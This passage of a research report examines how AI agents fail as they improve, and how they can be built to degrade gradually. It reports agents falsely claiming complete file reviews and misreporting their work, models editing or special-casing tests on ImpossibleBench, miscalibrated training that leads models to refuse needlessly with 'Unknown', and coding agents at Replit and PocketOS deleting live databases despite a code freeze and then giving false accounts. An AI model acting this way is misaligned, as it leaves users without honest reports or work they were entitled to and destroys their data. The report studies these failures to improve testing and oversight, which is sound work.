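The following imaginary figures show how this could cancel out gains in accuracy:

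| | Older pair of models | Newer pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the first model gets wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those on which the second gives the same wrong answer | 30% | 70% |
| Errors that a comparison would miss | 6% of questions | 7% of questions |

The first model makes half as many errors, but slightly more of them go undetected. Neither study shows that the effect is this large in practice.

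Some of the similarity may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly seem to share an error, and such cases make up a growing share of apparent mistakes as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may converge on the closer ones. But in Wu and Xiao's tests, two different models often failed on the same questions, so shared errors are still a problem in 2026, at least where a missing definition misleads models.

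### Forecasting new failures

The most obvious way to anticipate a failure is to extend a trend from smaller models, but inverse scaling shows that this can give badly wrong predictions. A forecaster who assumed that the decline on all 11 contest tasks would continue would have been wrong about PaLM's largest model on seven of them. On the prompt injection task, a forecaster who saw only the smallest models would have made the opposite mistake and predicted steady improvement. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) likewise warns that performance on a benchmark may be good at small scale and then suddenly get worse. Some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and a finer measure can make those easier to predict. But a finer measure of the true reward would not have helped with the imaginary agents above, because their true reward kept rising until they switched strategies.

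Measuring the exploit directly might have helped. Developers could have looked for rare cases in which a smaller agent found it by chance, or trained a smaller agent to use it and recorded the agent's score. Both methods require developers to already know which exploit to look for.

Rare failures are also easy to miss in ordinary testing. If a model fails dangerously on one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding no dangerous failures. Over a million user requests, the model will fail dangerously about 100 times.

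In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether it does. They then measure how the highest probability grows as they add prompts, and extend the trend.

Suppose the worst of ten prompts has a one in a billion chance of producing dangerous instructions, the worst of 100 has a one in 10 million chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts makes the worst case 100 times as likely. If that continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a one in ten chance, although a test of the first 1,000 would almost certainly have produced no dangerous output.

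Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method depends on the test prompts resembling those users will send. The trend may no longer hold if users make a new kind of request or attackers search for weaknesses.

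It also forecasts what one model will do across more prompts, not what its successor will do, so a developer would have to repeat the estimates for each new version. Repeating them could reveal that a known failure is becoming more likely before it shows up in ordinary tests. But if an older model cannot carry out an exploit at all, sampling from it won't show when a newer one will start to.

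## Do failures become harder for people to notice?

Failures can become harder to notice as AI systems improve, even though there are fewer of them. Stronger agents complete more of the work they are given, but they seem no more likely to report it when they leave something out. People also tend to check less carefully as a system improves, and when failures are rare, they see too few to learn where to look.

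### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which coding agents review large sets of files. The five jobs include auditing the security of a billing service, checking 240 mathematical proofs, and using 519 documents to plan a software team's next stretch of work. Each set was small enough for the models to take in at once. The prompts did not encourage the agents to cut corners, and each agent had to explain how it had scoped its review.

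The researchers tested 12 models, usually 20 times on each job, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 runs. The agent falsely claimed that its review was complete in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 28%, and admitted it in 20%.

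Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have done a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Each job also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that reported success while failing.

| What the agent did | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
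| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Skipped files and said so | 77% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was partial. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, and their users had no such warning.

The agent failed to report some defects it had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in the runs where it approved the proof, its report gave the faulty step in its correct form without flagging the change, and the model said it had checked the argument line by line. Someone who read only the report would have found nothing wrong with the proof.

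### Do stronger agents admit more?

Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews were misleading, in either the Claude or the GPT family. The table lists each family's models from least to most capable. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, covers only reports that did not mention a gap.

| Model | Reviews that opened every file | Incomplete reviews that didn't disclose the gap | Reports admitting no gap that were complete |
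|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 42% |

A report from the strongest model in each family is more trustworthy than one from the weakest, mainly because the stronger model is more likely to have opened every file. But when a report from Claude Fable 5 mentioned no gaps, the model had still left at least one file unopened almost half the time.

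A second experiment shows more directly how models can fail less often but admit a smaller share of their failures. The researchers ran the six models in the table 600 times with instructions to delegate parts of the job to other agents, and 600 times with delegation banned. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Those that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12, while misleading reviews, which admitted none, fell only from 276 to 183. Misleading reviews therefore rose from 81% to 94% of the incomplete ones. The rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%. The experiment tested delegation, not capability, though a more capable model could produce the same pattern if it mostly eliminated the failures it would have admitted.

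Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for appearing to finish a job. A harder or more tedious job takes more effort to do, but no more effort to claim as done. They did not test this explanation. They note that OpenAI tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

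These percentages don't describe agents' everyday work. The benchmark has only five jobs, and the researchers made them demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### False reports in everyday use

Studies of real coding sessions also find inaccurate reports, though serious inaccuracies seem uncommon. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for severe cases in 8,600 sessions, partly from the same collection, and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success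 in about 2%.

Yang and colleagues also studied cases where an agent withdrew a claim after a user challenged it. In 69% of these cases, the claim had overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

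In cases like these, where users caught the error, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. People may never discover a false claim about something that doesn't cause a visible error.

An agent's log often contains evidence of a failure even when its report contains no sign of it. Yang and colleagues built an AI checker that compares the two, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports (macro-F1). Few people read the log, because avoiding that work is one reason to use an agent.

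### When a task has no honest solution

Programmers who don't want to rely on an agent's report usually run automatic tests instead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing coding problems and altered their tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. The models could edit the tests, but they were discouraged from doing so and told to stop and explain if a test was faulty. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, for instance by changing the test or writing code that treated it as a special case.

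OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on problems from real software projects in which one answer had been altered, but only 2.9% of the time on simpler problems altered in the same way. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

How often models cheated depended at least as much on their instructions and options as on which model was used. On the simpler problems, when the tests contradicted each other, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, giving models a way to end the task and ask for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% in GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% in o3, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models could evidently often tell that something was wrong, but they were much more likely to report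 it when they had an easy way to do so.

Newer results suggest that models take shortcuts most often on tasks that are hardest to do honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the existing answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a security test that a setup error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat until it triggered an alert in the institute's own systems.

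If a system takes shortcuts mostly on the hardest problems, its success rate on them can look too high. A user would see passing tests where an honest agent would have reported failure, and might conclude that the system can solve harder problems than it actually can.

Users and developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable sign of failure, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026).

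### Better systems, less attention

People can still catch errors that come without warning, but only if they examine the work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI system affects how carefully people do this. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of job applicants from 44 résumés. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI system that was right either about 85% or about 75% of the time.

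Recruiters who used a better AI system judged applicants less accurately than those who used a worse one. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to follow its recommendations automatically. Those with the worse system learned to work with it and improved. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

Whether a more accurate AI system improves final accuracy, after people have checked its answers, depends on how much more accurate it is. Suppose people catch 60% of the errors of a system that is right 75% of the time, 20% of the errors of one that is right 85% of the time, and none of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. If they never overrule a correct answer, the final accuracy is 90%, 88% and 99%. A small improvement in the system can therefore lower final accuracy because people pay less attention, but a large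 one more than makes up for this, even though the remaining errors go unnoticed.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when people don't know where a system's limits are. In the experiment, 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, those who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

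Another group of consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4, or 60% if they had also been trained to use it. Graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly even when the answer was wrong, so a manager who judged by the writing would have been less likely to suspect a problem. Current models might well get this task right, but users would face the same difficulty with any task just beyond a newer model's abilities.

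Researchers on automation had described a similar trade-off before language models existed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As systems took over more of a job, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people did worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was greatest once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. The trade-off is known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

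*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, found no such trade-off among licensed operators in nuclear control room simulators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. The trade-off is well supported in experiments, but it may be weaker among highly trained professionals doing complex work.

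Agents could make the problem harder, because they may keep acting after they have gone past their limits. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first when a company's software breaks down and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein expects this to work for many incidents, but worries about a complex incident in which the agents make things worse before anyone joins in. People would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, possibly while the agents were still making changes. This is only a prediction, but it shows why a person who steps in only after the agent has failed may face a harder job than the agent did.

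### Guessing where a model will succeed

People who can't check every result have to decide which ones to trust. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these decisions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed participants whether an answer from a person or a language model was right, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

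People's expectations about what a language model would get right followed regular patterns, but the models often did not perform as expected. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. People had seen enough good answers from the stronger model to trust it on questions that it got wrong.

A stronger model can do more damage than a weaker one if mistakes are serious and people have a poorer idea of where it fails. Suppose people trust the weaker model on 40 questions out of 100, and it gets 38 of those right. They trust the stronger one on 90, and it gets 75 right. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the weaker model scores 36 and the stronger one 60. If a mistake loses ten points, the weaker model scores 18 and the stronger one −75.

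The models in that study are old by late-2026 standards, and a model that got nearly everything right would leave little room for misplaced trust. The results still suggest that how safely people can use a model depends on more than its accuracy. It also matters whether the model makes mistakes where people expect them, or at least avoids questions it can't answer, as Zhou and colleagues found older models often did.

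### The arithmetic of rare failure

A user can learn about a system's failures only by encountering some of them. The following table compares a system that fails on one task in five with one that fails on one in 500, for a user who assigns ten tasks a day and notices every failure.

| | Fails 1 task in 5 | Fails 1 task in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | Half a day | 50 working days |
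| Chance of a failure in the first 20 tasks | 99% | 4% |
| Chance of a failure in the first 100 tasks | Almost 100% | 18% |
| Task by which half of users have met a failure | 4th | 347th |

A user of the first system sees about ten failures in a working week and can start to notice what they have in common. A user of the second needs about two years to see ten. If that user checks only one result in ten, they will see about one failure in two years, and by then a newer model will probably have replaced the system.

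People can also read too much into a clean record. A system that fails on 3% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. So 100 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. More generally, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n successes in a row is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails on fewer than one task in 500 would therefore require about 1,500 successes in a row, or 150 working days of testing at ten tasks a day.

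The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If a user's first 1,500 tasks were all routine, the user would learn little from them about how the system handles an unusual one.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Self-driving taxis have a strong average safety record but still fail in some unusual conditions. An independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,030 expected for human drivers.

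On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on one freeway, and a separate incident on another had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued service on ordinary streets.

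A problem like this barely shows up in an average crash rate. Closures make up a small share of all driving, and a car that drives into one without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash figures. Suppose a fleet meets 100 closures in a million miles and wrongly enters three of them. Its failure rate at closures is 3%, but a passenger could take hundreds of rides without encountering a closure.

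It is also hard to confirm that a rare failure has been fixed. Technopolis News reports that the problem persisted after Waymo took corrective steps over similar incidents in May. If such incidents happen once every two months on average, then by the rule of three the developer needs about six months without one to show that a fix has reduced the rate, unless it can recreate the conditions in testing.

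These failures were unexpected but visible. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral clip of a car trying to pass a police traffic break. A regulator also had the power to act. When an agent skips a file in a private code review, there are no bystanders to record the failure.

### Fewer failures can still mean less harm

A system that fails much less often may do less harm in total, even if each failure is harder to notice. Waymo's record on injuries is an example, despite the problems at closures. The following figures for two imaginary office agents show how large the effect can be if an error costs $10 when someone catches it and $200 when nobody does.

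| Per 1,000 tasks | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 2 |
| Share that people catch | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 40 | 1.4 |
| Total cost of errors | $9,600 | $286 |
| Average cost per error | $48 | $143 |

An error by the newer agent is much more likely to go unnoticed and costs three times as much on average, but the total cost is still about 97% lower. On these numbers, a company that kept the older agent because its mistakes were easier to spot would spend much more overall.

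The comparison can change if people respond to an agent's better performance by giving it more work or more important work. If the company gives the newer agent 20 times as many tasks, and an uncaught error costs $400 because the tasks matter more, the total rises to $11,320, which is more than the older agent's errors cost. The company also gets 20 times as much work done, so it may still be better off.

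The calculation also treats errors as independent. If many copies of one agent share a weakness, as models often do, an unusual situation can trigger the same mistake in all of them at once. The average harm per error is then a poor guide to how much harm the errors could do on the worst day, particularly when nobody can undo it.

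## How can agents be built and tested to degrade gradually?

The most dependable way to make an agent's failures less severe is to limit the damage it can do, because limits still hold when nobody realises the agent is failing. Developers can also have an agent hand over tasks it is likely to fail, train it to report its confidence honestly, or split its work into small steps and check each one. These methods can prevent more failures, but they work only if the agent or a checker recognises a likely mistake in time.

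### When to hand a task over

Suppose an agent can hand a task to a person, which takes $5 of that person's time, and an undetected error costs $100. If the agent has a 90% chance of success, acting costs $10 on average, so handing the task over is cheaper. At 98%, acting costs $2 on average, so acting is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 95%. In general, if handing over a task costs c and an undetected error costs L, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above 1 − c/L.

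*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's confidence matches its true chance of success. If its confidence is always five percentage points too high, an agent with a 95% threshold is in effect using a 90% threshold.

The rule also fails if confidence does not discriminate. Here are three imaginary agents that would each get 90 of 100 tasks right, working with a person who makes no mistakes:

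| Stated confidence | Tasks handed over | Unnoticed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on every task | 0 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 90% on every task | 100 | 0 | $500 |
| 99% on 80 tasks and 54% on 20, both accurate | 20 | 0.8 | $180 |

The agent that always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it hands over everything and so saves no work. If it were overconfident by six percentage points, it would hand over nothing, and the cost would double. Only the agent whose confidence varies with its chance of success gains much from the rule.

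Models also differ widely in how readily they hand decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases.

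That level was 53% for GPT-5 mini, 81% for Qwen3.5 397B and 91% for GPT-5 nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would hand over more than half of their cases even if the predictions were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less willing to ask.

These prompts did not specify how bad an error would be compared with asking, so no single threshold was correct. But if an error is four times as bad as asking, an agent should act only when its accuracy is above 75%. By that standard, GPT-5 mini would act too often, and the Llama model would ask far too often. At 95% accuracy, a needless request does five times as much harm as acting would on average. Too many requests could also make people less careful, because someone who has approved 50 harmless actions in a row may stop reading them.

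Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned at length. With a four-to-one cost ratio, Qwen3.5 9B chose the option with the lower expected cost 62% of the time by default, 64% when the prompt gave the ratio, and 79% when it also reasoned. GPT-5 mini improved from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the Qwen model to calculate the expected cost in writing before deciding. It made the right choice in all but one borderline case, even on a set of film recommendations it had not trained on. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Estimating the chance of success is therefore harder than the calculation, which is easy to teach.

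An agent can also hand over a task partway through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when it should do so by comparing the expected loss from continuing with the expected loss from handing over as the work proceeds. How far the agent falls short of a perfect policy depends on how well calibrated its running estimate of success is. The paper identifies confident errors as the main obstacle, since an agent that gives a wrong answer a high chance of success will continue instead of handing over.

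### Training for honest confidence

Ordinary training for reasoning rewards a model for right answers and ignores its stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which asks the model for an answer and a confidence q, then gives it this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

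Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%.

A model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right. It therefore also gains by finding the best answer it can. That depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. Doubling the penalty for poor confidence makes it profitable to fail on purpose:

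| Chance of being right | Average RLCR reward | Average reward with the penalty doubled | Reward for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen in practice. They trained a small Qwen model on questions whose source documents were sometimes missing. Compared with training for correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to under 10% on the hardest. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. With another badly balanced reward, accuracy on the hardest questions fell to 2%. Models trained on such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown"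 with 0% confidence instead of trying to answer. RLCR's own reward caused little or no loss of accuracy on most of the test sets.

With this kind of needless refusal, the user loses answers that would have been right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, labelled as such, is more useful than "Unknown", because the user can decide whether to check it. Needless refusal still looks like good calibration, because a model that gives up and reports 0% confidence is never overconfident.

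Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63% and 62%). The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69.

The improvement was smaller on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. If an agent's confidence were 21 points too high on some task, a 95% confidence threshold would let it act when its actual chance of success was 74%. In the earlier example, acting would cost $26 on average, compared with $5 for asking. The trained model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

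Well-calibrated confidence estimates take extra computation. RLCR models wrote an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for models given ordinary training, because they analysed their uncertainty before stating it. Without that analysis, they wrote 113 tokens, but their calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

An agent's calibration also depends on which tools it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after it was trained to use search. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after the model was trained to run code. The researchers suggest that search results are noisy and make a wrong answer seem better supported, while code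 gives definite feedback. Training with calibration rewards cut the search agents' calibration error by up to 68%, and the benefit carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to state separate confidences for their evidence and their answer, which could help a user decide which to check.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends this training to long tasks. At every step, the agent estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed, and training compares each estimate with the outcome. In simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

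Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC of confidence in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a set of text-based games, it did get better at telling attempts apart early in a run, but the gain disappeared when the researchers looked at whole runs. On this evidence, the training is more useful for deciding whether to start a task than for noticing that a run has gone wrong.

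None of the models in these training experiments had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much leading models would gain.

### Splitting work into checkable steps

Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, described earlier, shows how far error correction can extend what a weak model can do. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. Because the model never received the full record of the work, it could not lose track of a growing history or copy mistakes from it.

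The system accepted a move only when it led by three votes, and it discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but the filters reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and such shared errors are the main threat to voting.

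The method needs small steps, because votes on long stretches of work rarely match. A model that gets 99% of moves right would produce a perfect 500-move sequence less than 1% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable solution rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

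The steps must also be easy to check. The system counted two votes as equal only if they matched exactly, which works for disk moves but not for paragraphs with the same meaning and different wording. At every step, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether a model could carry out a given plan. They leave open how many important tasks people can break up in this way.

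Voting moves the boundary outward because a single wrong vote no longer ruins the task. But it also makes success drop more abruptly as the steps get harder, because the chance that wrong votes win rises much faster than the error rate of each vote.

Tracking disagreement among the votes can restore some of the lost warning. If 1% of votes are wrong, four votes will disagree on about 4% of moves. If 4% are wrong, they will disagree on about 15%. An operator would see disagreement rise as the steps got harder and could stop the system before a wrong move won. This works only for random slips, since a misconception that affects every vote produces no disagreement.

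Voting is expensive even with a cheap model. The system needed at least three calls for each of 1,048,575 moves, or more than three million in all. For many jobs, one attempt followed by an independent check, such as an automatic test, would cost much less.

### Limiting the damage

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business run by Jason Lemkin. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change the software, and had repeated the instruction 11 times in capital letters.

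The agent then wrongly said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a restore was impossible. Lemkin later posted that the restore had worked, according to LatestLY. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced false test results and made-up data.

Separating the live database from the development database would have helped most, because an agent with access only to the development database could have run the same commands without touching live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within days, along with a better restore function and a planning-only mode for the agent. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says that the company later made the separation standard for new apps.

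The code freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says that Replit's system had no way to enforce it. A permission limit would have blocked the commands whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

Asking for help when unsure would have been a weaker protection. If losing a live database costs $100,000 and asking costs $5, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99.995% sure that the action is safe. No method in this section can estimate confidence nearly that precisely. For irreversible actions, it is safer for the surrounding software to require approval however confident the agent is.

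A restore saved the data, although the agent's false report nearly prevented it. People therefore need a way to restore data without relying on the agent's reports. Replit's documentation now describes checkpoints that let a user move an app backward or forward through its history, and a way to return the production database to an earlier point.

Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and one command could delete both without confirmation (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*).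 The agent's access token also had much broader permissions than the job required. The company eventually got the data back (The Verge, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*).

An agent needs to ask less often when its actions can be undone. If an undo function reduces the cost of an error from $100 to $10, the confidence the agent needs to act without asking falls from 95% to 50%. The saving depends on somebody noticing the error while they can still undo it.

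Checkpoints also save work. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of a ten-hour job, and people discover failures only at the end and start again, the job takes 16.7 hours on average. With a reliable check and a saved copy after every hour, it takes 10.5 hours on average, plus the time for the checks. If a check misses an error, the next checkpoint saves the error too.

A spending limit caps how much an agent can lose, however abruptly it fails. But if each purchasing agent has a limit of $200 a day, 1,000 copies could lose $200,000 in a day by all making the same mistake, so a company also needs a limit on their total spending.

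When an agent reaches a limit, it should leave work that people can use and a clear account of what is missing. The agent's summary is a poor source for that account because agents often falsely claim to have read everything. In a review of 200 files, for example, a separate program could compare the file list with the agent's log and label the result "140 of 200 files opened". This would keep a partial review from passing as a complete one, though it wouldn't prove that the agent read those 140 files carefully.

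Permission limits also have drawbacks. An agent that can't change live data can't fix an urgent fault in it, and each approval takes time and attention. The limits are easiest to justify for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

### Testing past the point of failure

A single accuracy score can't show whether an agent degrades gradually. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing agents repeatedly and under varied conditions, and their protocol includes most of what a better test would need. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly combines repeated runs, altered inputs and deliberate faults. It borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers break parts of a working system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps running.

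A test of gradual degradation could work as follows:

1. Choose one kind of work and vary its difficulty in small steps, for example by making each level 1.5 times as long as the last. Continue until the agent fails almost every time, then go a level or two further. Include some tasks that are impossible, to see whether the agent admits it.
2. Use many different tasks at each level and run each one about five times. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. With 25 tasks it is about 20. More runs of the same task can't replace more tasks, because they show how consistent the agent is on that task, not how well it does on others.
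3. Ask for the agent's confidence before it starts and again when it finishes, and give it an easy way to stop and hand over. Compare the two figures on failed runs. If confidence rises on those, the agent's review of its own work is misleading.
4. Repeat the test with reworded instructions and with faults in the tools. Include obvious faults, such as a timeout, and hidden ones, such as a search that returns plausible but wrong data.
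5. Sort the results into successes, failures that the agent flagged and failures that it did not. Record the harm that each failure would have caused in real use, and how often the agent flagged work that was correct.

The type of fault may matter a lot. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with random tool faults, even though a 20% chance of a fault per call means a ten-call task has an 89% chance of at least one. But *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which also tests wrong content, timing failures and badly structured data, concludes that larger models are not more tolerant of faults. An agent can retry after an error message, but it has to notice when a normal-looking reply is wrong.

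The main results to report are the width of the boundary, the share of failures the agent flagged, and the severity of the failures it didn't flag. The table below shows imaginary results for two agents, both tested on 100 tasks at each of five lengths. For simplicity, each agent attempts a task only once, and each length is double the one before. A flag costs $5 of a person's time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
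|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 95% | 99% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 80% | 95% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% | 5% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 5% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Length at 20% success divided by length at 80% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Failures flagged | 100 of 250 (40%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Successes flagged needlessly | 10 of 250 (4%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
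| Unflagged failures | 150 | 25 |
| Average cost of an unflagged failure | $40 | $300 |
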